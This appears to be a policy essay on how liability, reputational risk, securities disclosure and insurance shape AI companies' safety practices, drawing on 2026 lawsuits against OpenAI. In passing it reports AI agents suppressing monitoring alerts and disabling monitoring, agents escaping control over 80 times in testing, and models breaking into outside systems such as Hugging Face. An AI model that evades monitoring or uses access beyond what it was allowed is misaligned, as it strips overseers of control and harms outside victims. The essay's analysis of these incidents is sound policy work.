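Reputational damage has the same upper limit as liability, because a scandal can't cost a company more than its entire value. It also depends on the type of harm, since people react most strongly when the harm is visible, happens quickly, and is obviously one company's fault.

Gemini's pictures of racially diverse Nazis met all of these conditions, since anyone could make one in seconds and post it with Google's name attached. A chatbot that gradually made a million people a little lonelier would meet none of them, because the harm would take months, no screenshot could show it, and many of those people might have become lonely anyway.

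Blame would also be hard to assign for some catastrophes. If a terrorist used three companies' models and a textbook to make a biological weapon, each company could plausibly argue that its own model had made little difference. Each company's communications chief would therefore have less to fear from such an attack than from an offensive picture made by the company's own model.

A company can also suffer bad publicity for disclosing a danger. In early October 2026 OpenAI reported that AI agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used both disclosures against the company when he sued it over the Hugging Face break-in, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face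 hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If he's right, a rival with the same problem could have avoided giving Bonta this material by publishing less.

Secrecy also has risks. Hugging Face disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, so OpenAI couldn't have kept the incident quiet. Bonta also accuses the company of a lack of transparency. A communications chief therefore has good reason to recommend disclosing an incident with an outside victim, who will probably talk. The case for disclosing a near miss in the laboratory is much weaker if reputation is all that counts, even though other companies could learn just as much from it.

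### When a warning becomes evidence

A written warning can help a plaintiff show that a company should have foreseen a harm. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable". He points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and alleges that it didn't follow its own internal policies. He also quotes a warning by current and former employees about losing control of AI.

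Other officials want the internal record. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Florida's attorney general accused OpenAI of "suppressing internal safety warnings" when announcing a suit over ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General).

On November 12, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' leaders at length. It includes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" and a Google DeepMind paper about harms that could permanently destroy humanity. The plaintiffs agree with these warnings and ask the court for an injunction.

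Securities law gives lawyers a reason to put dangers in writing, because investors may later sue a company that sold them shares without disclosing a serious risk. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* raised the question of how the lawyers preparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's share sales would word the risk of ending civilisation. In an amended filing dated November 10, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits quoted the warning in their complaint two days later.

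A cautious lawyer might respond by asking safety staff to call instead of write, or to send their concerns only to the legal department, where attorney-client privilege may keep them out of court. Florida's accusation comes closest to alleging this, but it is unproven. If it did happen, the Safety Advisory Group and the board would see fewer written warnings, and new employees would have to rediscover old problems.

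A company needs records to prove that it was careful. A warning helps the company's defence if it led to a fix, and hurts it if the company ignored the warning and released the model. An employee who objects in writing therefore increases the legal risk of overriding them, even if they have no formal veto. This leverage is strongest for harms that could plausibly lead to a lawsuit, and is probably weak for a catastrophe so large that the company couldn't pay the damages anyway.

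### Do enforceable promises come out weaker?

OpenAI may be an example of a company that promised less once SB 53 made its promises enforceable. The coalition Not For Private Gain calls the legally binding *Frontier Governance Framework* a "watered-down version" of the voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, and identifies four weaknesses in the binding document:

- It leaves out the halt on developing Critical models.
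- OpenAI "may" ask outsiders for input, while the voluntary framework commits it to working with them on tests.
- It leaves out SAG's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards.
- It largely applies to models that OpenAI deploys externally, while the voluntary framework also covers internal use.

Tyler Whitmer, one of the coalition's authors, is also a lawyer for the nonprofits that sued in November, so this comparison isn't neutral. The comparison also omits the binding framework's lower threshold for severe harm and its two extra categories of danger. OpenAI's enforceable promises therefore cover more dangers but commit it to less when a model turns out to be dangerous.

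OpenAI explained in May that the *Preparedness Framework* includes internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", and that the new document, written to comply with the law, applies the relevant parts. The company therefore left its more demanding promises out of the new document. Critics had already claimed that OpenAI violated California's AI safety law when it released an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. That claim would have given OpenAI's lawyers a good reason to draft narrowly, but the evidence that it influenced them is grade D.

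The voluntary promise has still had more visible effect than the binding framework. OpenAI slowed Astra in August under the promise's rule about Critical models, and the framework has no such rule.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argues that strict commitments can also distort risk assessments. Suppose a finding of "Critical" automatically stops a project and costs $200 million. Anyone who wants to continue then has a reason to dispute the finding, ask for another test or interpret the threshold narrowly. Without the automatic stop, staff could admit that the model is probably dangerous and argue separately about what to do.

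The evidence on this is mixed. Such pressure could have affected Anthropic's close decision that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, though no public evidence shows that it did. OpenAI's treatment of Astra counts against Karnofsky's argument, because the company applied an expensive rule when it merely couldn't rule out that the model was Critical.

Companies can also relax a commitment without changing the assessment. OpenAI used to promise not to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk", but dropped that limit in April 2025, as Fortune reported. Karnofsky's employer, Anthropic, gave up some of its own strict commitments in February 2026, so it benefits from his argument.

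Even if he's right, removing the automatic stop would leave some of the pressure. A report that a model is dangerous would still embarrass the executives who released it and interest a plaintiff's lawyer. Assigning the assessment to people who don't suffer from a delay might help more.

### Where lawyers and safety staff want the same thing

California's suit is an example of how concerns about liability and catastrophic risk can call for the same precautions. Bonta filed it on November 16, and says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A safety researcher who worries about losing control of a much stronger model and a lawyer who only wants to avoid the next lawsuit would both want better isolation and monitoring.

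The remedies Bonta seeks also avoid part of the judgment-proof problem. Damages come after the harm and can't exceed what the company owns. Bonta also wants an injunction, a court order that would force OpenAI to change its practices before something worse happens, and he wants the company to give up any profits from its risky practices. He argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it endangers the general public. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) puts the case in terms similar to Weil's, arguing that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

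If a judge grants the injunction, OpenAI's lawyers might gain something close to a veto over dangerous tests, because the company would need their advice on whether a test complied with the order. The suit concerns development and testing, so the order might not affect releases.

Legal caution and safety seem to conflict again in the investigation. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. Defendants normally hand over as little as possible, but this makes it harder for outsiders to learn what went wrong 80 times. Pusateri says OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports and has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

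The suits over chatbot users' deaths create a more ordinary incentive. The victim is a particular person, a chat log may record what the model wrote, and the company can afford the damages. Families and states have brought many claims. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that Florida's complaint has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and that the state also has a criminal investigation. A general counsel and a safety researcher could easily agree to hold back a model that responds badly to suicidal users.

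The legal department and the safety team agree only about harms that have led to lawsuits. Suppose the safety team can run more tests of long conversations with teenagers or more tests of whether the model helps with biological weapons, but not both. The legal department has an obvious reason to prefer the first, because companies have been sued over such conversations.

### What insurers won't cover

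The Washington think tank CSIS, citing The Information, reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that by April 2026 state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. CSIS argues that many businesses are effectively unable to take on activities without insurance.

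That is probably true of many companies that buy AI, but it hasn't been true of the largest companies that make it. According to Econofact, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI couldn't buy as much insurance as it might need to cover litigation. OpenAI has kept releasing models. Some AI companies have considered "self-insuring", which means setting aside investors' money for claims.

Insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents, and they worry that one mistake could cause a huge number of claims at once. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said that insurers can't afford a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" (*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*). Safety staff fear much the same kind of event, but an insurer can protect itself by refusing to cover it, while everyone else remains exposed.

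The exclusions may still make developers more careful to avoid smaller claims. In Shavell's model, insurance weakens the incentive to take care when the insurer can't observe how careful the customer is. Without insurance, the invented company has to pay the $100 million claim itself, which strengthens the general counsel's case for a delay.

For the $10 trillion catastrophe, the company may not even want insurance. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend 70% of the premium on losses they'd never have to pay. For the AI company, the share would be 95%. This is why Weil wants to make insurance compulsory. But a law that required cover for the full amount might ban the model in practice, since nobody could sell the policy.

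### Has liability changed what companies do?

The best evidence that lawsuits affect OpenAI's conduct comes from Bonta, one of the officials who later sued it. In September 2025, after the Raine family's lawsuit, he said he had met Sam Altman and other leaders. He found them responsive and thought OpenAI was working urgently to make ChatGPT safer for children, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

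The lawsuit may have sped up those changes, but OpenAI also had a strong reason to please Bonta, who was still reviewing its restructuring. The suit had brought terrible publicity too, so a department other than legal may have pressed for the changes.

The response to the break-in is also hard to interpret. OpenAI paused training and added safeguards months before California sued, so the suit can't have caused those steps, but the company's lawyers could foresee a lawsuit.

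A better test would compare companies that had similar incidents but faced different lawsuits. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but Bonta's suit names only OpenAI. If OpenAI now tightens its testing much more than Anthropic and Meta do, that would be weak evidence that the suit mattered, because OpenAI's incident was arguably the most serious and the nonprofits have sued all three.
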